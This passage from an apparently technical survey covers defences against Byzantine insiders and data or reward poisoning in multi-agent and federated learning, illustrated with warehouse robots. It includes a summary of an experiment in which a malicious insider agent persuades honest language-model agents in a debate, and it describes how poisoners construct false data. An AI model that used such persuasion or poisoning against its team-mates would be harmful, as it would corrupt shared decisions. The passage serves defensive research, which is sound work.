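Sun and Wang also designed a learning algorithm whose expected security regret is at most the expected response gap plus a term that grows, ignoring logarithmic factors, like

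H²S√(AK)

where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of possible plans. If the attackers always do their worst, the response gap is zero and the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. An attacker that does its worst from the start therefore gives the planner what it needs to defend itself, while a patient one does not. The algorithm never has to work out which agents are compromised.

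So far, this result shows only what is possible in principle. Each episode requires solving an optimisation problem for which Sun and Wang do not establish an efficient method. The constants are also large. Suppose five robots each choose between two aisles, so that A is 32, and there are ten states and four steps per episode. The bound in their theorem then takes about 100 billion episodes to improve on the trivial bound, which assumes that the team loses everything in every episode.

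### Filtering messages and training for the worst

A median or trimmed mean protects a network because a false number does no harm until an agent uses it, but an action has its effect as soon as an agent takes it. If robot 4 blocks aisle 7 and makes a delivery late, ignoring its messages will not clear the aisle, and deleting the delay from robot 3's records would only make them less accurate. Sun and Wang say this is why the standard Byzantine defences are not enough for their problem.

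A team can learn a policy that still works tolerably when a team-mate turns hostile. Suppose robot 3 gets a reward of 10 for taking aisle 7 if it is clear and 0 if robot 4 blocks it, while aisle 5 always gives 7. If robot 3 trains with an honest robot 4, it learns to take aisle 7. If it trains against the worst possible robot 4, it learns to take aisle 5, which guarantees 7 but gives up 3 on every trip when robot 4 behaves honestly. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely a team-mate is to be hostile, which the worst-case calculation leaves out.

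Sun and Wang review several versions of this idea. Some train a team while its membership changes, or against a population of attackers so that it prepares for more than one. Another adds a training penalty that makes policies less sensitive to malicious actions. A Bayesian version assigns each agent a probability of being compromised, which a pure worst-case approach ignores. Nika and others (2024) computed equilibria that hold up when an attacker corrupts any agents, up to a fixed number, after deployment.

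In the language-model debates, the insider works through messages, which filters can screen. Ju and colleagues tested three filters as well as adversarial training of the honest agents, so filtering and training can be compared directly.

| Defence | Correct answers without the insider | Correct answers with the insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 25% |
| Filter designed for numerical consensus | 68% | 46% |
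| Filter on the meaning of messages | 68% | 37% |
| Filter based on confidence | 68% | 32% |
| Adversarial training | 71% | 69% |

The filters recovered less than half of the loss because the insider's messages were well formed and looked like any other argument. In the gathering game, the filter on meaning reduced agreement from 46% to 25% even with no insider present.

For the adversarial training, Ju and colleagues ran the insider against the honest agents and sampled several replies from the agents each time it tried to sway them. They then trained the agents to prefer replies that kept the answer they had given without an insider. This rewards consistency whether or not the original answer was right, so it could have made the agents ignore good arguments. The agents' accuracy without an insider rose slightly, which suggests that the training did not have this effect here.

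The trained agents also resisted the earlier persuader, which they had not trained against, and answered 68% of questions correctly instead of 43%. But Ju and colleagues did not retrain their insider against the hardened agents. An attacker that can practise on a copy of these agents might find arguments that still work on them.

Guarantees that rely on an attack budget do not help against an insider that misbehaves constantly. They assume a clean environment that an attacker disturbs to a limited extent, and their bound on the learner's loss grows with the total disturbance. A compromised robot can ignore the plan at every step for as long as it belongs to the team. If the reward in each episode is at most 1 and the bound includes the number of corrupted episodes as a term, a robot that misbehaves in all K episodes raises the bound to at least K, which is as much as the team could lose anyway.

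Budget guarantees and security regret also use different benchmarks. A budget guarantee compares the learner with the best policy for the clean environment, which takes aisle 7 and earns 10 in the last warehouse example. Security regret compares the learner with a reward of 7, the most that any policy can guarantee when robot 4 is always ready to block that aisle.

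## Is an insider stronger than a data poisoner?

A malicious robot 3 can send anything that false data could make an honest robot 3 send, because it can invent the same data and run the protocol on them as specified. In the earlier notation, P(x̃) is one of the outputs y that an insider can choose.

An insider can also do things that no data would make it do, such as skipping the consensus step. In the earlier example, a manoeuvre gave three robots rewards of 0, 0 and 9, and robot 3 raised the others' estimates of the team average from 3 to 9 by skipping that step. If robot 3 averages properly but trains on a false reward, that reward has to be 27 to bring the team average to 9. If rewards are capped at 10, the highest average a false reward can produce is 10/3, or about 3.3.

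An insider therefore has every option that a poisoner of the same robot has, and usually more. But the additional options do no more harm if false data can already achieve the attacker's goal. When rewards have no upper limit, a false reward of 27 has the same effect on the final estimate as skipping the consensus step. The argument applies only when both attackers corrupt the same robots, so it doesn't cover an outsider who can alter every robot's rewards.

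### When false data can match false messages

In one kind of system, false messages give an attacker no advantage in reaching a target, as Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*. The system is *personalised federated learning*, in which each user n has a model of their own, θₙ, and everyone shares a global model, ρ. An autocomplete program might work this way, with a shared model of the language and a separate model of each user's habits. Training minimises

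Σ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + λ Σ ‖ρ − θₙ‖²

Lₙ is the *loss*, which measures how badly user n's model fits that user's data Dₙ. The second term penalizes differences between the users' models and the global one, and λ sets its weight.

In each round, the server sends ρ to the users, who update their own models. Each user then returns a *gradient*, here 2λ(ρ − θₙ), which shows how that user's part of the penalty changes with ρ. The server adds up the gradients and moves ρ a small step in the opposite direction, towards the users' models.

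The attacker is one of the users and wants to bring ρ to a target. It can send false gradients, as long as they eventually settle at a fixed value, or it can invent a dataset and follow the protocol. By the theorem, if false gradients can bring ρ to the target, some dataset can bring it as close to the target as the attacker likes, and the reverse also holds.

The proof first replaces the false gradients with a false model, then replaces that model with data. Suppose λ is 1 and four honest users have so much data that their models stay at 1. The attacker wants ρ to be 0. When ρ is 0, each honest user sends 2(0 − 1) = −2, for a total of −8, so the attacker must send +8 to keep ρ at 0. A user whose own model was −4 would send the same value, 2(0 + 4) = 8.

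The attacker now needs data that will train its own model to the value −4. It can write questions and pair them with the answers that such a model would give. If a model answers by multiplying the question by θ, one such example is the question 1 with the answer −4. With half the squared error as the loss for each example, 10 copies of this example bring ρ to 0.14, 100 bring it to 0.016 and 1,000 bring it to 0.0016. Farhadkhani and colleagues also proved that for linear regression, a single exaggerated example can hit the target exactly. Here the question 1 with the answer −12 would achieve this, though a check for outliers might catch such an extreme answer.

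Each assumption supports a particular step of the proof:

| Assumption | Step that needs it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The false gradients settle at a fixed value | From gradients to a model | No single model reproduces gradients that keep changing |
| The server's step size is constant | From gradients to a model | ρ may stop moving because the steps have become tiny, even though the gradients don't cancel out |
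| The losses are convex, or bowl-shaped | From gradients to a model | The gradients may cancel out at several points, so training with the false model may end at a different one |
| A user who supplies enough examples of a model will learn that model | From a model to data | The attacker may find no dataset that produces the model it needs |

Deep neural networks generally violate the last assumption. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not its behaviour, so no set of examples can determine the parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that the theory still essentially applies if training changes only the last layer. The attacker must then be able to create inputs with whatever internal representation it needs.

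The theorem sets no limit on how much false data the attacker may use, but the attack can work with little. In a 2022 experiment on recognising handwritten digits, ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and an attacker with 2,000 made the global model classify 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and so on. Some of the attacker's images had pixel values outside the normal range, and a version of the attack restricted to valid images needed far more images.

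*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tested whether false data could also match false gradients in deep networks. Gradient attackers can adjust at every step, whereas poisoners usually prepare their data once, so Bouaziz and colleagues let the poisoner adjust at every step too, to make the comparison fair. The poisoner started from a malicious gradient and searched for images that would produce a gradient close to it. Each image contained 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the number of parameters in a typical network, so many gradients had no matching image.

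The network sorted images into ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. With a basic training algorithm and plain averaging, false gradients reduced accuracy to about 10% even at 1% of each batch. With the same share of false images, the most effective of three attacks made training collapse in three of four runs. The difference was much larger with Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates. False gradients still reduced accuracy to 10%, while false images, at 20% of each batch, reduced it only from 67% to between 61% and 63%. False data could therefore do as much damage as false gradients, but much less reliably.

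### When false messages do more harm

A model's *generalisation* is how well it performs on data it did not train on. Boudou and colleagues proved in 2026 that Byzantine workers can damage generalisation more than poisoned workers can. Their proof relies on *stability*, which is measured by replacing one example in the honest workers' data, training again and finding the largest difference between the two models' losses on any new example. If that difference is always small, the model must perform about as well on new data as on its training data.

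In their setting, the server knows that up to f of the n workers may misbehave. It looks for the n − f gradients that vary least among themselves and averages those. For convex losses, the worst attack adds an amount of instability that grows like

f/(n − f) if the workers are poisoned

√(f/(n − 2f)) if they are Byzantine and f is at least n/3

With 5 of 15 workers misbehaving, these formulas give 0.5 and 1. The formulas leave out constant factors that may differ, so Byzantine workers do not necessarily do exactly twice the harm. The gap becomes meaningful as it grows. With 500 of 1,001 workers misbehaving, the formulas give about 1 and 22.

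One reason for the gap is that Byzantine workers can send arbitrary values. Suppose every valid example is a number between −1 and 1, and a worker's gradient is the average of its examples. Of ten honest workers, five hold only 1s and five hold only −1s. Five poisoned workers can send at most 1 each, so the server's result cannot exceed 1. Five Byzantine workers can each send 2. Because the five 2s and the five honest 1s have a lower variance (0.25) than the ten honest gradients (1), the server averages the 2s and 1s and gets 1.5, which no valid data could produce.

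Byzantine workers can also react to what the other workers send. If one honest worker has a single example changed from 1 to 0, its gradient falls slightly below 1. The Byzantine workers detect this and send an enormous number instead, which the server discards. At every training step, the server therefore averages only the ten honest gradients and gets almost 0 instead of 1.5.

Poisoned workers can't do this, because they commit to their data before training begins, but they can still set up near-ties. Suppose a server averages the two closest gradients out of three. The honest workers send −1 and 0, and a poisoned worker sends 0.99, so the server averages 0 and 0.99. If one changed example moves the 0 to −0.01, the closest pair is now −1 and −0.01, and the average drops from 0.495 to −0.505. But such a change can replace at most f of the n − f gradients that the server averages, and the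 data limit how large each gradient can be, which is where the ratio f/(n − f) comes from.

Boudou and colleagues also constructed a case in which the generalisation error equals the instability divided by 4(n − f), so the gap in stability becomes a gap in performance on new data. Their lower bound for Byzantine workers applies to this particular averaging rule and worst-case data.

It also leaves out small minorities of attackers. If 3 of 15 workers are Byzantine, the server averages 12 gradients. The 3 attackers and one honest group of 6 make only 9, so any set that includes the attackers must also include workers from the other honest group. The attackers must then send more moderate values to avoid being discarded. In simulations with 15 workers, Byzantine attacks did more harm than the worst poisoning for every number of attackers from 1 to 7. But Boudou and colleagues conjecture that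 when fewer than a third of workers are attackers, the two differ only by a constant factor under this rule. In a fleet of five robots, the proven separation begins at two malicious robots.

### Why the theorems do not conflict

Farhadkhani and colleagues' 2022 theorem is about where an attacker can steer the global model, while Boudou and colleagues' is about how much a trained model can depend on one example. An attacker may be able to steer the model to every target with false data that they could with false gradients, even if false gradients can make the trained model depend more on a single example.

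The assumptions of the 2022 theorem also remove both advantages of Byzantine workers. With the squared penalty, sufficiently extreme data can produce any gradient, so a poisoner can send arbitrary values too. The theorem also covers penalties that limit the length of an honest gradient to λ, which lets the server discard anything longer, so neither attacker can send arbitrary values. Reacting to other users cannot produce a model that a fixed dataset couldn't, because the false gradients must settle at a fixed value.

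Boudou and colleagues object that the equivalence covers only ordinary averaging, which offers no protection against misbehaving workers. The objection is fair for the squared penalty, but the penalties that limit gradients also limit each user's influence, and in the 2022 experiments the gradient attack failed against one of them. The equivalence therefore also covers systems with some protection, though not the robust rule that Boudou and colleagues studied.

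In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) proved that, for a broad class of losses, the smallest bound a defence can guarantee on the trained model's error on honest workers' data is of the same order against both kinds of worker. Boudou and colleagues explain that this error depends on how accurately the server estimates the right direction at each step, and that both kinds of worker distort that estimate to a similar degree in the worst case.

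### What changes in reinforcement learning

All these results concern *supervised learning*, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the correct answers. The model's current state does not affect which examples it receives. In online reinforcement learning, the current policy determines what data the robot collects next, and several of the assumptions behind these results fail.

First, a poisoner doesn't always commit to its data before training. Nobody can write robot 3's log in advance, because it depends on where the robot goes. An attacker can fix a rule in advance, such as a reward of −3 for every trip down aisle 7, but the number of false rewards robot 3 receives then depends on its policy, and so indirectly on what the other robots send. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attacker chooses each false reward after reading the learner's table. An insider is therefore not the only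 attacker that can react during training, though it is still the only one that can send messages unrelated to any data.

Boudou and colleagues' measure of stability also stops being meaningful, because changing one early reward may change the policy, and with it every later trip. The training runs with and without that change then differ in far more than one example, so the proofs no longer apply. Performance on new data is also often a secondary concern. A warehouse operator, for example, mostly wants a high return in the same warehouse.

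Both steps of the equivalence theorem's proof can fail in reinforcement learning. The return is generally not a bowl-shaped function of the policy's parameters, so the gradients can cancel out at many different policies. In temporal-difference learning, the critic's target, r + γV(s′), also changes as the critic learns, so its updates are not the gradients of a single fixed loss. The step from a model to data requires examples that cover every kind of question, but a robot that has learned to avoid aisle 7 stops collecting examples about it.

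Offline learning is closer to the supervised case because the log is fixed, though it usually still lacks convexity. The closest match to the supervised case is the consensus network's estimate of the team-average reward under fixed policies, which is a linear regression. Neither theorem covers such a network, but the three robots show the same pattern. If rewards are unlimited, false data can bring the estimate to the same value that an insider can reach by skipping the consensus step. If rewards have a ceiling, the insider can move the estimate further than false data can.

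The supervised models also leave out physical interference. Their workers influence one another only through the server, whereas a robot that blocks an aisle changes what actually happens to the other robots. An insider can therefore also attack through physical interference, although a peer limited to its own actions cannot always force a policy that false rewards would.

### An outsider who reaches every robot

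The argument that an insider is at least as strong as a poisoner works only when both corrupt the same robots. Compare what the five robots send in a single step if robot 3 is an insider, and if an outsider can alter everyone's data:

Insider: P(x₁), P(x₂), y, P(x₄), P(x₅)

Outsider: P(x̃₁), P(x̃₂), P(x̃₃), P(x̃₄), P(x̃₅)

Neither attacker can do everything the other can. The insider can send a message y that no data would produce, but it can't change the data behind the other four messages. The outsider can change all five messages, but only to values that the protocol would produce from some data.

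Whether an insider or a data poisoner is more dangerous depends on the system and on each attacker's limits. Suppose five robots each correctly estimate the reward for a manoeuvre as 3, and a server takes the median of the estimates they send. If one robot is an insider and sends 100, the median is still 3. If an outsider instead lowers every recorded reward by 1, all five robots send 2, so the median is 2 and the server has no outlier to discard.

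Now suppose the server takes a plain average, and the outsider can alter only one reward in a thousand, by at most 1. The outsider can move the average by no more than 0.001, while robot 3 can set it to any value.

Theorems that count misbehaving workers, f, do not fit this outsider's attack. If f counts only robots that break the protocol, it is 0 and the guarantee holds, but it covers only learning from the falsified data. If f counts every robot with any false data, it is 5, and the robust rules discussed here require f to be less than half of n.

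The nearest result in these papers comes from Farhadkhani and colleagues in 2024. Besides f workers whose data may be entirely false, they allowed b of the m examples held by every worker to be false. The smallest error that a defence can guarantee is then of the order of

(f/n) · ζ²/μ + (b/m) · σ²/μ

where ζ² measures how much the honest workers' average gradients differ from one another, σ² measures how much the gradients of individual examples vary within one worker's data, and μ describes how steeply the loss rises around its minimum.

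If an attacker can falsify 20% of all the data, the formula gives 0.2ζ²/μ when it corrupts all the data of one worker in five, and 0.2σ²/μ when it corrupts a fifth of every worker's data. Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that concentrating the false data in a few workers is more harmful when workers' data differ greatly, as they often do in practice. But if all the workers draw on identical data sources, ζ² is 0, and only the attack spread across every worker leaves an error of this kind.

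This formula is for supervised learning, and it limits how many examples are false, not how false each one is. Many reward attacks can change every reward, but only by a limited amount. The earlier attack that made aisle 5 look better than aisle 7 changed each reward by only 0.3. If an outsider does this to every robot's log, no robot has accurate records of those trips.

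## What a defended learner can still lose

Even the best defence may leave a learner with some loss. An *upper bound* is an amount that a particular algorithm's loss never exceeds, while a *lower bound* is an amount that every possible algorithm must sometimes lose at least. If an attacker can alter a share ε of a pool of data, the lower bounds stay above zero however much data the learner has. But if the data are labelled by source and only some of the sources are malicious, the loss can shrink towards zero as the honest sources gather more data.

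### Two warehouses with the same log

Suppose robot 3 learns offline from a log of 1,000 trips, with 50 trips for each of 20 combinations of state and action, and each trip earns a reward of 0 or 1. An attacker may alter any 10 records, or 1% of the log. Spread over the whole log, these changes would shift the average rewards by only about 0.01. But the attacker can make all ten changes among the 50 trips that took aisle 7 from one junction. If 20 of those trips earned a 1, their true average is 0.4. Changing ten 0s to 1s raises it to 0.6, so aisle 7 now looks better than aisle 5, whose true average is 0.5.

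A cautious learner may know that ten records could be false, but it still can't determine which aisle to take. The same log could come from a second warehouse where aisle 7 really has an average reward of 0.6 and nobody has altered anything. Whichever aisle the robot chooses, it loses 0.1 in reward per trip in one of the two warehouses. A log of a million trips would not help, because the attacker could then alter 10,000 records and produce the same averages.

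Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved the general result. With S states and A actions, at least one combination accounts for no more than 1/(SA) of the records. An attacker who spends the whole allowance there can shift that combination's average reward by SAε. Over an episode of H steps, the learner's unavoidable loss is then of the order of

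HSAε

The bound holds even if the attacker changes only rewards and knows only how the log was collected, not what is in it. It also holds if the learner chooses how to collect the data, as long as it must choose before it knows anything about the environment.

The factor SA makes this worse than the usual result in robust statistics, where the error in estimating one average depends on ε but not on the size of the problem. A reinforcement learner estimates many averages from one pool of data, and the attacker can choose which one to corrupt. If ε is 1% and there are 100 state-action combinations, the attacker can falsify every record of the rarest combination.

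Zhang and colleagues also designed an algorithm that comes close to this limit when the log covers all the combinations well. With unlimited data, its loss is at most on the order of H³SAε, so only the dependence on H remains unsettled.

When coverage is poor, the learner also needs to know ε. Suppose 1% of the trips in a log used aisle 7 and each earned a reward of 1, while trips through aisle 5 earned 0.5 on average. If the log is clean, aisle 7 is better by 0.5. If an attacker altered 1% of the log, the true reward for aisle 7 may be 0. An algorithm that reliably finds the best policy in clean data has to choose aisle 7, so it loses 0.5 in the second case. No algorithm can do well in both cases without knowing which one it faces. An online learner could avoid this problem by taking aisle 7 more often, which would force the attacker to falsify many more trips.

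### Losses while learning online

In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let the attacker watch each step of online learning and then replace the reward and the next state with anything it likes, in at most a share ε of the episodes. They proved that no algorithm can be sure of finding a policy within

ε / (2(1 − γ))

of the best one, even with infinite data. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.05. The argument again uses two environments that the attacker can make look alike. The bound lacks the factor SA, but nobody had shown in 2021 that an online learner could always do this well. The algorithms in the same paper lose an amount of the order of √ε if the false rewards are bounded and ε^¼ if they are not, or 0.1 and 0.32 for ε = 0.01 without the constants. They also need a policy that already explores the environment reasonably well.

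How the unavoidable error grows with ε depends on what honest rewards can look like. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) allows honest rewards to include rare, very large values and proves that an error of the order of √ε is then unavoidable. Suppose a trip pays 10 once in a hundred times and 0 otherwise, so that the rare payment adds 0.1 to the average. An attacker who can falsify 1% of the rewards can invent that payment, and the learner can't discard it as an outlier because it may be real. The paper's algorithm, which takes a trimmed mean of past rewards for each state and action, comes close to the √ε limit.

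Other researchers limit the total corruption C, the sum of the attacker's changes over all T episodes, and measure the learner's regret. Even without an attacker, regret is of order √T. An attacker can add about C, for example by making the worse of two aisles look better until its budget runs out. The best possible regret therefore grows like √T + C, and researchers took several steps to reach it.

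*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) proved the first such guarantee for attackers who corrupt both rewards and transitions, with a bound in which C multiplies √T. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) replaced the product with a sum, but C was still squared. In the same year, Wu and others reached √T + C with an algorithm that needs C as an input, and proved that the dependence on C cannot be improved. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) then removed the need for that input.

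The table gives the bounds for a million episodes with a total reward of at most 1 each, omitting constants, logarithmic factors and the size of the environment. The comparison is rough because Lykouris and colleagues count corrupted episodes, while the later papers measure how large the changes are.

| Algorithm | Regret grows like | C = 100 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | (1 + C)√T + C² | 111,000 | No useful bound |
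| Chen, Du and Jamieson | √T + C² | 11,000 | No useful bound |
| Wei and colleagues | √T + C | 1,100 | 11,000 |

Wei and colleagues run several learning algorithms side by side, each prepared for a different amount of corruption, and pick one for each episode. Algorithms prepared for more corruption are harder to mislead but learn more slowly. The method balances the algorithms' regret so that it does about as well as the one prepared for the actual amount of corruption.

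If an attacker corrupts a fixed share ε of the T episodes, C is about εT, and the average regret per episode is about 1/√T + ε. More episodes shrink the first term toward zero but leave ε unchanged. Like the ε-contamination bounds, the regret bounds therefore imply that learning from pooled data leaves a permanent loss unless the corrupted share shrinks.

### Environments too large for a table

Learners in large environments use features instead of a table, and with d features the offline lower bound becomes Hdε. Online, Wei and colleagues can achieve regret of the order of √T + C if rewards and transitions are linear in the features, but the algorithm needs impractical amounts of computation. Their efficient version has regret of the order of √((1 + C)T). For a million episodes and C = 100, that is about 10,000, compared with 1,100 for the impractical algorithm. For a more general class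 of function approximators, they proved only the weaker kind of bound and did not settle whether the better one is possible.

If there are more features than records, earlier offline bounds say nothing useful. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, improved on them for environments where only s of the d features matter and the learner doesn't know which. Their bound on the loss is of the order of

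H³√(sκε)

where κ is larger when the log covers the best policy less well. The comparable earlier bound has d in place of s. With 10,000 features of which 25 matter, the new bound is smaller by a factor of 20.

Tran and colleagues had to switch to an actor-critic method to get this result. Offline learners usually subtract a penalty from each action's value in proportion to how uncertain that value is. When the learner doesn't know which features matter, these separate penalties add up and make it far too cautious. The actor-critic method avoids them. The version with the best bound needs a lot of computation, and a faster one has a weaker guarantee. Neither removes the permanent loss, because the term with ε doesn't shrink as the log grows.

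### Comparing sources instead of records

Chen and colleagues showed in 2022 how a server can use source labels to remove the permanent loss. Their estimator, *Weighted-Clique*, calculates an average from m sources that can contribute different amounts of data. A share α of the sources may be malicious.

An earlier example had four honest robots that reported 250 trips each and a false one that invented 4,000. Suppose they all report the reward for a manoeuvre whose true average is 3, and that the noise σ, the typical distance of one trip's reward from that average, is 1. The server proceeds as follows:

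1. It averages each robot's rewards. The honest robots' averages are 2.95, 3, 3 and 3.05, and the false robot's is 9.
2. It caps the number of trips that count for each robot at the (2αm + 1)-th largest number reported. With one false robot in five, this is the third largest, so the 4,000 invented trips count as 250.
3. It draws an interval around each average, extending (σ/√n) × √(2 log(2m/δ)) in both directions. Here n is the capped number of trips and δ is the chance of failure that the server accepts. For δ = 0.05, each interval extends 0.21 either way.
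4. It finds the largest group of robots whose intervals all share a point. The honest robots' intervals share the stretch from 2.84 to 3.16, and the false robot's interval is far outside it.
5. It averages the group's results, weighted by their capped numbers of trips, and gets 3.

The false robot would do better with a smaller lie. If it reports 3.36, its interval just touches the others, so it stays in the group and the result rises to 3.07. But if every robot had 25,000 trips, the intervals would be a tenth as wide and the honest averages would normally be about ten times closer together. The largest lie that keeps the false robot in the group would then move the result by only about 0.007.

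The cap in step 2 guarantees that at least 2αm + 1 sources have intervals of the narrowest width. The server discards at most αm sources, and at most αm are malicious, so at least one honest source with a narrow interval stays in the group. The interval of every malicious source in the group must overlap that honest source's interval. A malicious source can get a wider interval by reporting few trips, but then its average has little weight.

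### How much source labels are worth

With 100 sources of 10,000 samples each, noise of 1, and 10% corruption, a server without labels has a single pool of a million samples. Individual honest samples typically lie about 1 from the true average, so false samples can too without standing out. If 10% of the pool is too high by 1, the average is too high by 0.1.

With labels, the server can compare the sources' averages. An honest average of 10,000 samples typically lies only 0.01 from the truth, so a false source has to stay about that close. If 10 sources in 100 are too high by 0.01, the overall average moves by 0.001. Random error in the honest data adds about as much again. For n samples per source, the two errors are of the order of

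σ(ε + 1/√(mn)) without labels

(σ/√n)(α + 1/√m) with labels

ignoring constants and logarithms. More data reduces the whole of the second expression but only part of the first:

| Samples per source | Error without labels | Error with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.101 | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1001 | 0.0002 |

The constants matter at moderate sample sizes. For 10,000 samples per source and δ = 0.05, the full bound that Chen and colleagues proved is about 0.04 rather than 0.002. It still falls tenfold when the sources gather a hundred times as much data.

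The calculation with labels assumes that the attacker controls 10 sources and can't alter the other 90. Labels don't help against an outsider who raises a tenth of the samples in every source by 1, because all 100 averages rise by 0.1.

### From averages to policies

Chen and colleagues built two learning algorithms on the estimator, for agents that each work in their own copy of the same environment. In the online one, *Byzan-UCBVI*, the server works backwards from the last step of an episode. At each step, it sends the agents its current value estimate for every next state. For every state and action, each agent returns its average of the reward plus the next state's estimated value, and the number of visits used to compute that average. The server combines the averages with Weighted-Clique and adds a bonus where the estimate is uncertain, so that the policy explores.

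All honest agents then follow the same policy, which keeps their amounts of data similar, so the cap wastes little of it. An agent requests a new policy only when one of its visit counts has doubled, so the number of updates grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. The server ignores agents that send requests too often. The agents never send their raw records.

Over K episodes per agent, the average regret of an honest agent per episode is at most of the order of

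H²S√A × (1/√(mK) + α/√K)

The first term is what the team would lose without an attack, and the second is the loss that the malicious agents add. With 100 agents, 10 of them malicious, the two terms are equal, so the attack doubles the bound. Both terms approach zero as K grows. Because the agents don't share an environment, this regret doesn't include the harm that security regret measures.

The offline algorithm, *Byzan-PEVI*, subtracts the uncertainty instead of adding it, because it cannot collect more data to correct an optimistic guess. Compared with any chosen policy, it loses at most an amount of the order of

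Hp + √(κκ′) × H²√S × (1 + α√m)/√N

where N is the total number of honest episodes in the logs. The other symbols describe the coverage. κ compares how often the chosen policy visits each state with how often the honest logs do, and κ′ grows when some honest agents have far more data on a state than others. p is the expected number of steps per episode on which the chosen policy does something that fewer than 2αm + 1 honest agents have recorded. More data makes the second term vanish, but the first stays unless the new data fill the gaps.

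Two 2026 papers by Maity and Mitra give similar guarantees for federated Q-learning. *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* studies agents that can sample every state and action at every step. The malicious agents add an error of order √α/√n, where n is the number of samples per agent. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, from the following month, lets each agent learn from the one state and action it observes at a time and reduces the added error to about α/√n, a tenfold improvement when α = 0.01.

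Both algorithms change what the agents send. In ordinary federated Q-learning, each agent updates its own table many times between messages, so even honest tables drift apart and false ones become harder to spot. Maity and Mitra instead keep the shared table fixed while each agent averages many samples into one estimate of how the table should change. The honest estimates are then close together when the server takes the trimmed mean of all the estimates. The table needs few updates, so the number of communication rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of agents and samples.

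Chen and colleagues also proved that no method can remove the α/√n term, even if the server receives every raw reward. The proof needs only one state and one action. As in the pooled case, the malicious agents invent rewards that make two environments indistinguishable to the server, but the difference they can hide shrinks as 1/√n. The upper bound includes extra loss from rarely visited states, which the lower bound does not yet include. All the guarantees that use labels are for tables of states and actions, and the paper leaves the extension to function approximation as an open question.

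### When source labels stop helping

Labels help a server only if it can rely on honest sources outnumbering false ones. If half the sources report 3 and half report 4, nothing in the data shows which half is lying. Weighted-Clique therefore needs α below ½, and the learning algorithms built on it need α below about ⅓. Beyond these limits, more data only makes the two groups' conflicting estimates more precise.

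An attacker could reach those limits by enrolling under many names. With 100 honest agents, the condition for Byzan-UCBVI still holds if the attacker has 49 fake identities but fails at 50. The error also grows before that point, because it depends on α. The server must supply α to the algorithm, and a company that expects one in ten customers to be dishonest cannot set it correctly without knowing how many accounts each of them holds. The guarantee therefore depends on a check outside the algorithm, such as the trusted authority that Aiyer and colleagues use to tie each member to one key.

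Uneven data can cancel much of the advantage even when few sources are malicious. Suppose there are ten robots, one of them malicious, and the reward for aisle 7 is 0 or 1. One honest robot has driven the aisle a million times and the other eight 25 times each. The experienced robot's data alone could give the average reward to within about 0.001. But the malicious robot can also report a million trips, with an average that differs by 0.035. Only the other eight robots' 200 trips could show which of the two is honest, and 200 is too few to do so reliably. Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this problem, even one that is told the eight robots are honest. The error is at least of the order of 1/√200, or about 0.07.

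An attacker can also exploit places that few honest agents visit. Maity and Mitra drop the requirement that every agent cover the whole environment, but then honest agents must be the majority of those with data on each state and action. If 10 of 100 robots are malicious, and only 7 of them and 5 honest robots have data on aisle 7, the malicious robots control what the server learns about it. Chen and colleagues' offline guarantee is stricter and would require 21 honest robots with records of that aisle. In the attack on pooled data, the attacker also did the most harm by concentrating on the rarest combination.

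Corruption may also move between agents. If a hijacker takes over a different robot each night, after five nights every robot's log contains false records, so the guarantee for Weighted-Clique no longer applies. But only one robot in five sends false records on any single night, so a server that compares the robots night by night can still use the labels. Jadbabaie and others (2022) studied this kind of attacker for a simpler problem without states. Chen and colleagues report that, under the 2022 bound, the average loss still goes to zero, but the part due to the attack shrinks like (α/K)^¼ instead of α/√K. With α = 0.1 and K = 10,000 episodes, this part is 0.056 instead of 0.001.

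All these guarantees for labelled data assume that the honest agents learn in identical environments. Suppose instead that a company wants the average reward for a manoeuvre across its 100 warehouses, where 90 robots report 3 and 10 report 4. If all the robots are honest and ten warehouses are different, the average is 3.1. If those ten robots are lying, the honest robots' average is 3. The reports are the same in both cases, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them, no matter how many trips each robot makes. For supervised learning, the formula from Farhadkhani and colleagues in the previous section includes the same kind of permanent error.

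Chen and colleagues describe a variant of Weighted-Clique in which honest data may be off by up to a fixed tolerance, and the server widens every interval by that amount. The honest robots then stay in the group, but the error bound grows by a small multiple of the tolerance, and more data does not reduce this added error. If the server keeps the original intervals, they eventually become so narrow that honest robots in unusual warehouses fall outside the group, and the server treats them as liars.

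## Which defences work against which attacker

Every defence assumes some limit on what the attacker can or will do. Weighted-Clique assumes that honest sources outnumber malicious ones, and the corruption-robust algorithms assume that the attacker leaves most of the data unchanged. An outsider who slightly alters every robot's rewards violates both assumptions, so a defence against that attacker needs a different assumption.

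### Planning for every reward that could be true

A defence can assume that the attacker changes no more than it has to. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker that makes the smallest change to the rewards, in Euclidean distance, that puts its target policy ahead by a chosen margin. A learner built on this assumption can work backwards from the altered rewards to the possible original ones.

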